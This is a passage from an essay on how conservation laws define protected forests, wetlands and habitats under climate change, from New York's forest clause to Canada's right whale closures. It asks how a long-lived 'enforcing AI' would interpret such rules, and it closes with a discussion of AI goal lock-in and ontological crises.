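The majority refused to judge the trails by the number of trees per mile, just as the court had refused in 1930 to judge the bobsleigh run by its tiny share of the preserve. The two dissenting judges looked at the plan as a whole, which barred motor vehicles from 74 km of older trails in the sensitive interior, spared old trees and left the canopy closed. An enforcing AI that counted trees would have refused both projects, but one that weighed the trails' overall effect on the forest might well have approved the trails.

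The meaning of "timber" was also in dispute. According to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *New York's highest court rules against DEC tree cutting* (2021), the state's conservation department had an internal rule that trees under 3 inches thick were not timber. Counting seedlings and saplings raised the number of trees from 6,184 to about 25,000. The ruling didn't specify how much cutting is too much, and the dissenting judges feared that workers would hesitate to clear saplings from about 3,200 km of existing footpaths.

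In November 1950 a storm flattened trees across several hundred thousand acres of the Adirondacks. The state's attorney general let officials clear the fallen trees, although the clause's ban on removing timber, read literally, covered them. Some attorneys general had once read the ban that way, but the court had rejected that reading in 1930 and allowed measures against forest fires.

When New Yorkers want something the clause forbids, they amend the clause. An amendment must pass both chambers of the legislature in two consecutive sessions and then win a public vote (Lake Placid News, *It's not yet clear how verdict will change tree cutting on state land*, 2021). By 2021 voters had approved 19 amendments, for highways, ski trails and other projects. One, in 2017, set aside 250 acres of the preserve that small communities can use for certain public works, because its drafters thought a separate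 amendment for every modest project was too slow and expensive. In November 2025 voters approved another amendment, for an Olympic sports complex, on condition that the state add 2,500 acres to the preserve.

### Leaving wilderness alone or keeping its trout and trees

The U.S. *Wilderness Act* (1964) includes two requirements in its definition of wilderness. The community of life must be "untrammeled by man", meaning that people do not control it, and the government must manage the land "so as to preserve its natural conditions". Both requirements can be met only while land that people leave alone stays in its natural condition.

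Buffalo Creek, in Montana's Absaroka-Beartooth Wilderness, originally had no fish. The state stocked it with rainbow trout nearly a century ago, and the creek flows into Yellowstone National Park, where rainbow trout can interbreed with the native Yellowstone cutthroat trout. The Forest Service approved a plan to poison 73 km of streams and then have the state stock the creek with cutthroat. KXLF's *Federal judge nixes fish swapping plan in Absaroka-Beartooth Wilderness* reports that the plan allowed up to 81 aircraft landings and 60 days of motorised work. Agencies also propose such projects because high, cold streams could shelter native trout as the climate warms.

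In *Wilderness Watch v. United States Forest Service* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana recommended approving the plan, but Judge Donald Molloy rejected most of that advice and ruled against the Forest Service. The agency's own assessment had found that the plan would harm the area's wilderness character overall. Molloy also held that conserving cutthroat trout served no wilderness purpose in a watershed that had never contained them.

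*Montana fish poisoning plan dead in the water* (Johnson, 2026) quotes further passages from the order, including one in which the judge cited the agency's own guidance that managers should not use naturalness to "recreate historical conditions from an arbitrary point in time". Johnson works for Wilderness Watch, which won the case, and calls the ruling one of the most important for wilderness in decades. By March 2026 the Forest Service had not decided whether to appeal.

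The ruling follows naturally from a process definition, but it leaves in place the rainbow trout that people introduced. KXLF mentions an alternative in which crews would have killed the rainbow trout and left the creek without fish. This would have undone the earlier interference, but it would have required more poison and probably more helicopters. A process definition therefore needs a clause about interference that happened before the rule began, or an enforcing AI may end up protecting the results of that interference. Dee, in a law review comment, agrees with the decision but expects more such conflicts as warming puts pressure on native trout, unless agencies find less intrusive methods.

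In California, the Park Service and some of the same campaigners have clashed under the same Act over giant sequoias. Shive et al. (2025) report that the fires of 2020 and 2021 reached 82% of the tree's range and killed roughly 13–19% of its population. The National Park Service (2023) decided to replant severely burned groves in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks, some of them in designated wilderness. According to Wilderness Watch's *Helicopters and landscaping don't belong in Sequoia NP Wilderness*, the proposal was to plant up to 600,000 seedlings of sequoia and other trees on 1,100 acres. Wilderness Watch and three other groups challenged it in court.

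This dispute is partly about facts. The opponents point to scientists who found thousands of natural sequoia seedlings per acre in severely burned areas, while Shive et al. consider restoration urgent and essential. If enough seedlings come up and survive on their own, planting is unnecessary on either reading of the Act. Otherwise, managers must choose between leaving the groves untrammelled and keeping them as sequoia groves. The Act permits measures against fire, insects and disease, and lets managers use aircraft when this is the minimum necessary, but its drafters did not say whether planting trees after a fire counts as controlling fire.

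Several US agencies, including the Park Service, now sort such choices with a framework called Resist-Accept-Direct, which a group of federal scientists and partners developed around 2020. Managers who resist a change try to keep or restore an earlier state, those who accept it let it happen, and those who direct it steer the ecosystem towards a new state they prefer. Managers can use the framework to see their options and revisit them later, but they still have to decide which one to choose. Replanting sequoias where they grew before is resistance, while the opponents of replanting want managers to accept the change. Planting a more drought-tolerant forest on the same ground would be directing it.

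Whether an action resists or directs change also depends on the area considered. Stocking cutthroat in Buffalo Creek would direct the creek towards a state it never had, but it would resist a decline in the species as a whole. When Zachary Feiner and colleagues sorted Wisconsin's freshwater fishery policies by the framework in 2022, they found that managers were mostly resisting, as expected of agencies whose laws are based on past conditions and whose customers prefer them. An AI enforcing a strict baseline definition may only resist change, and one enforcing a strict process definition may only accept it. If the drafters permit the AI to resist, accept or direct change, they also have to give it a purpose to guide its choice.

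### Habitat where the species does not live

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects listed species, and the government has also designated critical habitat for many of them, though fewer than half. This habitat can include land where the species doesn't live, if it is "essential for the conservation of the species". Federal agencies must avoid destroying critical habitat when they build, fund or permit anything. Officials can therefore protect land before a species arrives, which seems ideal for a warming climate.

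The Supreme Court considered the limits of this power in *Weyerhaeuser v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), a case about the dusky gopher frog. When the Service listed the frog in 2001, only about 100 were left, all at one pond in Mississippi. In 2012 the Service designated about 625 hectares in Louisiana where nobody had seen the frog since 1965. The site had five excellent breeding ponds, but a dense timber plantation surrounded them, and adult frogs need open forest. The owners, including the timber company Weyerhaeuser, argued that frogs could not live there unless somebody replaced the trees.

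The court held unanimously that critical habitat must be habitat. It didn't define habitat and sent that question back to a lower court. The government gave up the designation of the Louisiana site in a 2019 settlement, so no judge decided whether land that needs modification can count as habitat.

The agencies then tried to settle the matter by defining habitat. The Federal Register's *Regulations for Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat* (2020) limited it to places that "currently or periodically" contain what a species needs. On the invented mountain, this would have excluded the ground above the boundary until the young firs there were old enough for owls to nest in. The agencies withdrew the definition in June 2022, after about eighteen months. Troutman Pepper's *Services Issue Final Rules Rescinding Trump-Era Habitat Definition* explains that they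 thought a single codified definition could get in the way of their work. As with the releases outside historical range, officials preferred to leave the term open.

In 2026 the dispute moved to the regulatory definition of "harm" to a protected animal. For about half a century, the definition had included serious damage to the animal's habitat that actually killed or injured it, and the Supreme Court had upheld this in 1995. The Federal Register (2026) published a rule on 14 July that rescinds the definition. National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reported that the change would take effect on 14 September and that three lawsuits had already begun. Congress had not changed the word "harm" in the Act. An enforcing AI that had only the Act's text could have defended either reading, with very different results for a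 private landowner who wants to fell the owls' nesting trees.

A week later, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued new criteria for excluding areas from critical habitat. The Act has long let the government exclude land if the benefits of excluding it outweigh those of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result. Earthjustice argues in a complaint that the new rule gives industry an effective veto. In 2024, the agencies eased the criteria for designating land that a species does not yet occupy, but in late 2025 they proposed tightening them again.

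Designations can stay close to where a species lives now. The Federal Register's *Designation of Critical Habitat for the Rusty Patched Bumble Bee* (2026) covers about 6,200 square kilometres of occupied habitat for an insect that once lived across much of the eastern United States. A map of occupied habitat is easier to defend in court than a forecast, but it will need redrawing if the bee moves.

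### Europe's listed habitats and the climate exception

European law protects types of habitat as well as species. The Habitats Directive of 1992 lists more than 230 types, including one that combines beech with silver fir. A type has favourable status if its range and area are stable or growing, the structure and functions it needs are likely to last, and its typical species are doing well. Governments must prevent a habitat type from deteriorating in the sites they have designated for it.

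This duty can require the opposite of the American wilderness law. In a 2005 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments may have to stop natural developments as well as human damage. If scrub invades a protected meadow, for example, somebody has to cut it. Officials responsible for the invented mountain might have to remove the oaks, at least while this could still save the firs.

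The Directive also allows the Commission to consider declassifying a site when natural developments justify it. An Italian company sought declassification of its land, saying that pollution from Milan's Malpensa airport had ruined the protected heath and woodland there. In *Cascina Tre Pini* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a government must propose declassification if a site can no longer contribute to conserving the listed habitats and species. But a government's failure to protect a site does not necessarily justify declassifying it. This addresses much of the incentive problem that critics of the novel-ecosystem label raised, because a landowner or ministry can't simply let a site decay and then get it declassified.

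The European Union added an explicit climate exception in its Nature Restoration Regulation of 2024. Member states must start restoration on at least 30% of the listed habitat area in poor condition by 2030, rising to 90% by 2050, and must keep restored areas from deteriorating significantly. They are excused from this last duty when the deterioration results from "unavoidable habitat transformations which are directly caused by climate change".

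Both "unavoidable" and "directly" would be hard for a machine to apply. Suppose drought weakens the firs, beetles kill them, and deer eat the seedlings that would have replaced them. Warming made the drought worse, but a government could have reduced the number of deer. A narrow reading of "directly" would exclude almost every forest, since trees seldom die of heat alone, while a broad reading would excuse nearly any loss in a warmer world. "Unavoidable", like "beyond practical return" in the definition of novel ecosystems, depends on technology and on how much a government is willing to spend.

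National plans offer little evidence so far of how governments will read these words. Member states had to submit drafts by 1 September 2026, and the European Commission then has six months to assess each one. Governments must explain in their plans how climate scenarios influenced their choice of measures and places. Eunews (2026) reported that campaigners used the deadline to call for plans that go beyond bureaucratic compliance. One of the organisations involved, the European Environmental Bureau, says more than 80% of Europe's habitats are in poor condition. The exception will matter later, when a restored habitat deteriorates and a government has to show that it couldn't have prevented this.

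### The character of a wetland

Governments that joined the 1971 Ramsar Convention list wetlands of international importance and undertake to conserve them. The test is each wetland's "ecological character", the combination of its components, processes and benefits to people at a given time. According to Muller and Whiterod, a central tenet of the treaty is to keep the character each wetland had when it was listed. In practice, this is a baseline definition that uses each site's own listing date.

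A government must report a change in character if it results from technological developments, pollution or other human interference. It is unclear how this applies to a drought that global warming has made worse. Watson's (2025) thesis on the Convention discusses the reporting duty together with what it calls "climate exclusion". A drafter could remove most of the doubt by stating whether the interference must happen at or near the site.

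Australia has tried to make ecological character measurable through limits of acceptable change. For each important feature, experts set a range that allows for normal variation. For instance, they might decide that a lagoon may be more than twice as salty as the sea in at most two years out of ten. Under Australian Government guidance, exceeding a limit may call for an investigation into whether the character of the whole site has changed, but it doesn't automatically mean that the government has broken its promise. The guidance also allows officials to update the limits to reflect a site's improved condition after restoration.

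The Coorong, a long coastal lagoon in South Australia, and the two lakes beside it show why a range is safer than a single figure. Australia listed the site in 1985. The lakes had been mostly fresh since 1940, when engineers finished barrages to keep out the sea, so the baseline was already a managed state. During the Millennium Drought, Lake Alexandrina fell from its usual level of about 0.75 metres above sea level to about a metre below it in 2009. The southern Coorong became more than four times as salty as the sea. Upstream irrigation had taken much of the river's water before the drought began. Australia had already notified the Convention in 2006 that the site's character had changed.

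Rain refilled the lakes in 2010, although parts of the Coorong recovered much more slowly. A machine that removed protection as soon as the lake fell below sea level, which had happened by early 2008, would have acted more than two years before the water came back. Unlike an automatic penalty, an investigation gives people time to find out whether a change will last.

Experts have since written a new account of what the site contains. The South Australian Department for Environment and Water's *Ecological Character Description 2015* separates critical features from non-critical ones, much as Jax advised. It also includes an assessment process from the Ngarrindjeri, the Aboriginal people of the area, who judge the site's health partly by its connection with their wellbeing. YourSAy's *Draft Ramsar Management Plan* reports that a state minister approved a new management plan with a revised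 boundary in June 2025. Neither the boundary nor the new description had yet received formal endorsement under the Convention. An enforcing AI would need to know which version applies while endorsement is pending.

### How often a lasting rule needs changing

New York's clause has lasted partly because it is difficult to change. The same wording failed as an ordinary statute because the legislature could weaken it within two years. But the clause might not have lasted if change had been impossible. The state could not have straightened dangerous bends in some highways, and voters who found the clause unbearable could have repealed all of it. A procedure between these extremes can discourage loggers and still allow a necessary road in time.

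Exceptions work faster than amendments but cover only what the drafters thought of. The Wilderness Act of 1964 included exceptions for fire, insects and disease. European legislators did not write an exception for climate change until 32 years after the Habitats Directive, and nobody can predict what exceptions drafted in 2030 will leave out.

Discretion fills the remaining gaps, and how it is used depends heavily on who holds it. New York's attorney general used it after the storm of 1950 to allow fallen trees to be removed to prevent fires. The Forest Commission had earlier used its own powers to sell off the forest it was supposed to guard. In 2026 the Interior Department began a broad review of its wilderness policies. Earthjustice's *Interior Faces Widespread Backlash Over Effort to Weaken Wilderness Protections* says more than 100 conservation organisations opposed the review. Earthjustice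 campaigns against it, so its account is one-sided, but the review does show that officials can revise policies their predecessors wrote. An AI with no discretion would resist such pressure well, but it would also have left the fallen trees in place in 1950 unless its drafters had included an exception for fire risk.

Voters amended New York's clause about once every six or seven years between 1895 and 2021. At that rate, a rule meant to last three centuries would need about 45 amendments, and each time the enforcing AI would have to recognise who was entitled to change it.

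## Boundaries and habitat definitions applied by software

Between late April and mid-November 2026, Canada's fisheries department issued 79 notices closing or reopening waters to protect right whales. None required a legislative vote, whereas amending New York's forest clause takes years. The department could issue them without one because its rule sets out a procedure for drawing boundaries rather than fixed boundaries. Officials still sign the notices, but most of the steps are mechanical enough for an enforcing AI to carry out.

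### Whales that left their protected areas

North Atlantic right whales feed mainly on a fatty crustacean about the size of a grain of rice. For decades they followed it to the same waters at the same time each year. *Rapid Climate-Driven Circulation Changes Threaten Conservation of Endangered North Atlantic Right Whales* (Record, Runge and colleagues, 2019) explains that governments relied on this regularity when they designated critical habitat, moved shipping routes and closed fisheries.

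Around 2010 the whales began to go elsewhere. Warm water had entered the deep basins of the eastern Gulf of Maine, between New England and Nova Scotia, where the crustaceans spend the winter. Sightings in the protected habitat of the Bay of Fundy fell sharply between 2004–2008 and 2012–2016. Over nine years, the number of crustaceans in a nearby basin accounted for 92% of the variation in September sightings in the habitat. A calculation based on climate velocity would have predicted these changes poorly, because the same crustaceans became more abundant in spring in the western gulf.

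For several years researchers didn't know where most North Atlantic right whales were feeding. Meyer-Gutbrod, Greene and colleagues report in *Ocean Regime Shift is Driving Collapse of the North Atlantic Right Whale* that from 2015 many of them turned up in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, which had busy shipping, a large snow crab fishery and no plan to protect right whales. Seventeen right whales were found dead in 2017, 12 of them in Canada. *North Atlantic Right Whale Causes of Death for Confirmed Carcasses* (2026), a case list from the US agency NOAA Fisheries, attributes four of the Canadian deaths to ships, with varying confidence, and two to fishing gear. The cause of the other six could not be determined.

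An AI enforcing the old boundaries could have kept every ship and trap out of the Bay of Fundy that summer without saving any of these whales.

### Closures that follow the whales

In 2018, Canada closed a large fixed area of the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence to fishing. The next year it shrank the area by about 63%, to cover the places where 90% of right whale sightings had occurred in May and June 2018, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2019 Management Measures to Protect North Atlantic Right Whales (NARW)*. In 2020, closures triggered by whale detections replaced the fixed one, according to Canadian Geographic's *environmental groups say emergency plan missing new right whale protection measures*.

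Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 fishery management measures* sets out the current procedure:

1. When an aircraft, a vessel or an underwater microphone detects a single right whale, officials close about 2,000 square kilometres around it for 15 days. The closure applies to lobster, crab and other fisheries that leave their gear unattended.
2. If nobody detects a whale there from day 9 to day 15, the area reopens, provided that two survey flights have found no whales.
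3. If bad weather grounds the aircraft, the area stays closed until two flights can take place.
4. If someone does detect a whale again from day 9 to day 15, the closure lasts another 15 days. In the Gulf, from 1 June, it lasts until 15 November.

In shallow water the closures last seven days, and crews with weaker ropes and fewer buoy lines can keep fishing after a single whale detection. The area closes to everyone if three whales are detected together, or a mother with a calf. Officials decide case by case outside the zones where the procedure applies, in areas where drafters expected few whales.

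A boundary can move several times in a season. According to its *Fishery notices related to North Atlantic right whales* (2026), Fisheries and Oceans Canada closed one block of nine grid squares on 29 April, reopened it on 12 May, closed it on 19 May, reopened it on 1 June and closed it again on 8 June. A week later, it extended that closure to the end of the season.

Ships have separate rules. The Government of Canada's *Canada continues strong protections for endangered North Atlantic right whales* (2026) describes a speed limit of 10 knots across more than 65,000 square kilometres of the Gulf, along with temporary slowdowns in the shipping lanes after a whale is detected. More than 99% of vessels complied with the mandatory limits in 2025, but only about 75% slowed down in the Cabot Strait, where the limit is voluntary.

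The case list from NOAA Fisheries gives this record for Canada up to July 2026:

| Period | Whales found dead in Canada | Living whales first seen in Canada with injuries likely to kill them |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12 | 3 |
| 2018 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 9, one unconfirmed | 2 |
| 2020–2023 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 to July 2026 | 0 | 1 |

Investigators attributed four of the nine deaths in 2019 to ships and none to fishing gear. Fishery closures don't slow ships, so these findings don't support blaming the deaths on that year's smaller closure.

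The large drop in deaths since then overstates the improvement. People find only about a third of the right whales that die, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2017–2026 North Atlantic Right Whale Unusual Mortality Event*. Carcasses also drift, and an injured whale can swim a long way before it dies. Fishing gear caused all the injuries in the last column, and these injuries continued after the deaths stopped.

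A study by Alex Cole and colleagues provides better evidence about the closures. It estimated how often whales and snow crab gear would have been in the same place without the closures, allowing for traps that crews moved to other areas and gear they lost. From 2018 to 2021, the closures reduced the risk of entanglement in this fishery by about 62%. The researchers then applied each year's rules to each year's detections. The 2018 and 2019 rules, which included a fixed area, did better in some months than the purely movable closures of 2020 and 2021, but the differences over a whole year were not significant. A fixed boundary in the right place therefore worked about as well as a movable one. Movable closures should be more useful when the whales next change their feeding grounds, provided that someone is listening for whales in the new area.

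The rule also covers active fishing more fully than it covers lost gear. A three-year-old whale called Division died off North Carolina in January 2026, tangled in fishing rope. NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale Health Updates* (2026) reports that markings on the rope matched those of a snow crab area in the southern Gulf. In an interview for The Weather Network's *North Atlantic right whale baby boom sparks cautious hope for endangered species*, a campaigner said that the rope was lost gear, which she thought had been in the water since 2020. If she is right, Division would still have become entangled even if every crab boat had obeyed every closure in 2025. Canada requires crews to report lost gear and pays people to retrieve it, but neither measure is part of the closure procedure.

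ABC News' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists* (2026) put the population at 382 in November, about 2% below the previous year's estimate. That figure is a poor test of Canada's closures, because the whales spend much of the year in American waters and their numbers also depend on the crustaceans they eat. In the 2010s, 15% of the females available to breed gave birth in an average year, compared with 47% in the decade before. Even if an AI ran the closures perfectly, the population could still decline because of changes in its food supply.

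### Boundaries drawn from daily forecasts

Canada's procedure takes effect after a whale appears, whereas EcoCast, a tool for a swordfish fishery off California, predicts where animals are likely to be. Hazen, Scales and colleagues described it in *A dynamic ocean management tool to reduce bycatch and support sustainable fisheries* (2018). The fishery's drifting nets also catch leatherback turtles, blue sharks and sea lions. The researchers modelled the ocean conditions in which each species occurs, and the software combines those models with each day's satellite data to map better and worse places to fish.

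The map also depends on weights that people choose. Suppose a simplified version of the tool scores a patch of sea 0.6 for swordfish and 0.3 for turtles, and subtracts the second score from the first. The result is +0.3, so the map marks the patch as recommended for fishing. If managers decide that turtles matter three times as much, the result is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3, and the map marks the patch as one to avoid, even though ocean conditions have not changed.

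In simulations of past seasons, closures drawn this way could be two to ten times smaller than the existing fixed ones and still protect the endangered species adequately. That is a strong argument for the approach in fishing communities that lose income to closures. *Revenue loss due to whale entanglement mitigation and fishery closures* makes a similar case for California's crab fishery, where managers close whole stretches of coast to protect whales. But EcoCast only advised crews, so its record doesn't show how they would have responded to a binding map. Congress has since voted to phase out the large drift nets those crews used, which will protect the turtles whatever weights EcoCast assigns.

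### Temporary reserves alongside permanent ones

*Coupled Networks of Permanent Protected Areas and Dynamic Conservation Areas* (2019) proposed using movable protection on land and in rivers as well. Permanent reserves would form the core of a network, preferably in places where the climate will change least. Temporary reserves would fill gaps between them while species are moving, and governments would lift the protection once no species needed it. Some temporary reserves would protect the same place, such as a migration route, for a season each year, while others would change location.

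Under the proposal, managers first ask whether an ecological process moves or varies enough to need temporary protection. They then consider how fast it moves compared with the time it takes to set up a reserve, and whether there is good habitat elsewhere in the landscape. Finally, they consider cost, enforcement and the interests of the people who use the land. One existing example of temporary protection is a programme in California that creates temporary wetlands on farmland for migrating birds, using forecasts of where the birds and the surface water will be.

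Temporary protection suits these cases because the competing uses are easy to reverse. A crab boat can lift its traps within days, and a farmer can drain a flooded field after the birds leave. On the invented mountain, a temporary reserve above the boundary could shelter the young firs at once, while a permanent extension might take years to negotiate. But if the old lower slope lost its protection in exchange, builders could build on it before the firs returned. The 2019 proposal recognises part of this problem. It depends on landowners managing the land well after protection ends, and it stresses that temporary areas should add to permanent ones without taking money from them. A long-lived rule could go further and allow temporary protection only as an addition, so that an enforcing AI could extend a boundary by itself but never shrink the permanent core.

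The high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, had no general procedure for creating reserves until the High Seas Treaty came into force in January 2026. Member countries can now set up protected areas there by consensus or, if that fails, by a three-quarters majority. A protected area must be "geographically defined", much as in the older biodiversity treaty, and each proposal must describe the area, state its objectives and include a draft management plan.

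That wording doesn't clearly forbid a boundary that moves by a stated formula, but the treaty doesn't expressly provide for one either. Sara Maxwell and colleagues had argued for mobile reserves on the high seas in the journal *Science* in 2020. The treaty's members can also adopt emergency measures for up to two years when a disaster threatens serious or irreversible harm. But existing organisations continue to regulate fishing and shipping, and the new treaty must not undermine them. An AI that tracked a turtle across the Pacific might therefore be authorised to redraw a reserve but not to stop a fishing boat inside it.

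### Forests that depend on a percentage

Software that maps ecosystems has to apply categories whose boundaries someone chose. Detecting right whales is fairly easy by comparison, since an animal either is a right whale or isn't.

Earlier satellite estimates of the world's forest area ranged from 32.1 to 41.4 million square kilometres. *Conservation policy and the measurement of forests* (Sexton et al., 2016) traces most of that gap to differing definitions of "forest". It counts more than 800 official definitions that a satellite could measure, all of which rely on a minimum percentage of tree cover. Under the UN climate convention, countries may set that minimum anywhere from 10% to 30%. Applying both limits to a single map of tree cover produced forest areas that differed by 19.3 million square kilometres, or about 13% of the Earth's land.

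The threshold also determines which losses count. The table shows whether software using each definition would report a loss of forest in three places that lose trees.

| Change in tree cover | Minimum of 10% | Minimum of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 35% | No loss, still forest | No loss, still forest |
| From 35% to 15% | No loss, still forest | Loss of forest |
| From 15% to 5% | Loss of forest | No loss, never forest |

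The largest loss of trees, in the first row, goes unreported under either definition. A stricter minimum doesn't give stronger protection everywhere, because it also excludes open woodland from the start. An enforcing AI could avoid some of these problems by tracking the percentage of tree cover directly, but a rule that bans deforestation still needs a threshold at which the ban applies. Tree cover would not reveal the change on the invented mountain, where a closed canopy of oak replaced one of fir.

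Many legal definitions also include facts that a satellite can't see directly. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization defines forest as land with at least 10% canopy cover, but it excludes land used mainly for farming and includes felled land where trees are expected to grow back. By that definition, the world had 41.4 million square kilometres of forest in 2025. The European Union adopted a similar definition in 2023 for a law against importing goods from land deforested after 2020. To help companies comply, the European Commission's scientists published a map of the world's forests as they were in 2020, but the map is not legally binding. A coffee farm under tall shade trees can look like forest from above although the law treats it as farmland, so someone has to check how the land is used.

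### How accurate the maps are

Even with an agreed definition, maps misclassify some land. In 2022, Zander Venter and colleagues compared three global land cover maps, each divided into squares 10 metres wide, with reference data. The maps classified 75%, 72% and 65% of the reference sites correctly. Accuracy was much higher for water (92%) and trees (81%) than for shrubland (47%) and grassland (34%). These maps use only about ten broad classes, so a rule that distinguishes fir forest from oak forest, or one finer type in the Global Ecosystem Typology from another, would be much harder for software to apply.

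In July 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that condenses a year of satellite images and other measurements into a short list of numbers for each 10-metre square. Researchers can train a classifier on those numbers with relatively few examples from the ground. In the company's mapping tests, its error rate was on average 24% lower than that of the other methods. The same reduction in errors would raise a map's accuracy from 75% to 81%. The Global Ecosystems Atlas, an international effort to map every ecosystem, has begun to use the data for places that nobody has classified.

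Small errors become a serious problem when an enforcer looks for change. A reserve of 100 square kilometres contains a million of these squares. Suppose that it hasn't changed at all, and that software separates forest from other land with 95% accuracy each year. If the errors fall at random, a square appears to change whenever the software is wrong in exactly one of the two years:

Apparent change = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

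The AI would report changes in 95,000 squares, and a real clearing of 500 squares would be almost impossible to pick out. In practice, many errors recur in the same places, which reduces the number of false alarms, and real clearings tend to form solid patches. Analysts also check a sample of squares by eye or on the ground and use the results to correct the estimated area. This correction works well for a national forest total, but it doesn't show whether a particular landowner has broken the law, so the site still needs to be inspected before a penalty is imposed.

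### Learning a legal definition from past decisions

Programmers can also skip the written definition and train a model on officials' past decisions. Greenhill, Druckenmiller and colleagues did this for American rivers and wetlands in *Machine learning predicts which rivers, streams, and wetlands the Clean Water Act regulates* (*Science*, 2024).

The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects "the waters of the United States", a phrase courts have spent decades interpreting. A landowner who wants to fill in a wetland can ask the Army Corps of Engineers whether the Act covers it. Researchers trained a deep-learning model on about 150,000 of the Corps' answers, together with aerial images and data on the terrain, soil and water at each site, to estimate the probability that the Corps would regulate a given spot. They then applied the model across the country.

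The results depended heavily on which legal rule was in force. Under a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, the model estimated that the Act covered about two thirds of streams and more than half of wetlands. Under a narrower rule that the government introduced in 2020, the estimate fell to less than half of streams and about a quarter of wetlands. The change of rule alone accounted for a difference of 1.1 million kilometres of streams and 14 million hectares of wetlands. Federal agencies could not have produced such an estimate by hand, and legislators can use one to see what a definition would cover before they adopt it.

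But the accuracy of such a model measures how well it predicts officials' decisions, and is only weak evidence of whether those decisions were right. If the Corps had overlooked a certain kind of seasonal stream for years, a model that overlooked it too would score well. The training cases also came mostly from people who wanted to build something, so the model's predictions were harder to check for remote wetlands that nobody had asked about.

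A federal court threw out the 2020 rule in 2021, and in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) the Supreme Court held that the Act covers a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. A wetland linked to a river only through the ground could therefore have been protected in 2019, unprotected in late 2020, protected again in late 2021 and unprotected since 2023. A model can't learn the new rule from the older decisions. The estimates for 2020 are a rough guide because that rule was also narrow, but retraining the model properly requires many new decisions from officials who have read the ruling and visited the sites.

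An enforcing AI trained on officials' decisions would lose its source of new training data if it replaced those officials. If it then learned only from its own decisions, it would repeat its first interpretation of a new rule, including any mistakes. Drafters who want an AI to learn from precedent would have to keep people deciding some cases independently, perhaps a random sample each year, and let those decisions override the AI's.

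### Targets and gaps in the data

In almost a decade of use, detection-triggered closures have followed the whales into waters that planners had not marked for them. Their main advantage over the other systems is that biologists can identify the whales from a photograph or a call, and nobody expects the definition of the species to change. The forest maps and the water model also track their targets well, but better sensors would not have settled how to define those targets. Countries define "forest" differently, and the meaning of "waters of the United States" changed several times in under twenty years.

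All of these systems also need a constant supply of new data. In December 2021 a power fault ended the work of Sentinel-1B, one of two European radar satellites that could map forests and floods through cloud. Its replacement didn't launch until December 2024. The other satellite kept working, so users still had data, but less often and for fewer places. An AI enforcing protections over three centuries would have to expect many such gaps, as well as new instruments whose readings don't quite match the old ones. It could mistake a change of satellite for a change in the forest unless the old and new instruments had both observed the same places for a while.

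When data are missing, Canada's rule keeps an area closed until the aircraft can fly. That is sensible during a week of fog, when fishers lose a few days of fishing. But if a government permanently cut the budget for flights, the same rule, read literally, would close waters after every acoustic detection and keep them closed until the season ended, whether or not any whales remained. Drafters would need to specify how long an AI may rely on its last good observation and who must pay for the next one.

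## Arguments about AI: whether a definition keeps its meaning over centuries

If governments paid for every survey flight and replaced every satellite on time until 2330, the enforcing AI would have exact data on what grew on the invented mountain. It would still need to determine what the drafters of 2030 meant by "fir forest", and they would no longer be alive to ask.

### Storing a goal along with a mind to interpret it

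Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper claims only that such institutions would be feasible, not that they are likely.

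The argument begins with storage. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and use the value that most of them share. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 80 million with nine. More efficient codes give similar protection with much less extra storage. Because a fire could destroy every copy in one building, the institution would also spread copies around the world.

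A stored text leaves out most of what its writer thought. Nobody can find out how the Bible's writers would have judged a dilemma created by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a mind as well, either a copy of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time discussing edge cases with the people who set the goal. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, explains the situation and asks for a ruling. The copy has had no experiences since it was stored, so only the briefing could have changed its values. To limit that influence, the institution can start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them compare their conclusions.

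This would be a large improvement on a written habitat rule. In 2030 the drafters could go through hundreds of imaginary forests with the AI, some burnt, some planted, some half oak, and explain which they would want to protect and why.

It would also require a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it. They expect the version needed here to be easier, partly because a dominant institution could keep rival AI systems out of use and so wouldn't have to compete with them. A parks agency couldn't do that, so its AI from 2030 might have to rule on an application a developer prepared with a model from 2130.

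### Text, meaning and fit

Error correction protects stored data and ensures that a program runs correctly. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, it does not protect against changes that result from correctly processing new information. Most goals have to be stated in terms of other concepts, and they consider it especially difficult when the meaning of those concepts shifts, since it is unclear what then happens to the goal.

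A long-lived rule can fail in three ways. Its text can change, through damage or tampering. Its meaning can change, so that a reader in 2330 takes "fir and beech forest" to cover different stands from those the drafters meant. Or the text and meaning can both survive, but the rule can no longer describe what is inside the boundary, because no fir and beech forest is left there.

Error correction deals with the first failure, and stored minds are meant to deal with the second. For the third, Finnveden and colleagues mention an extreme option, in which an institution halts technological progress and all other change in society so that it never faces an unforeseen dilemma. That might work for a ban on a weapon, since new weapons come from people, but it wouldn't work for a forest, because the firs would go on responding to warming that had already happened.

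### The corridor with a fifth place

An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent adopts a better model that lacks the things its goal refers to. For example, programmers might define a goal about temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what the goal now refers to.

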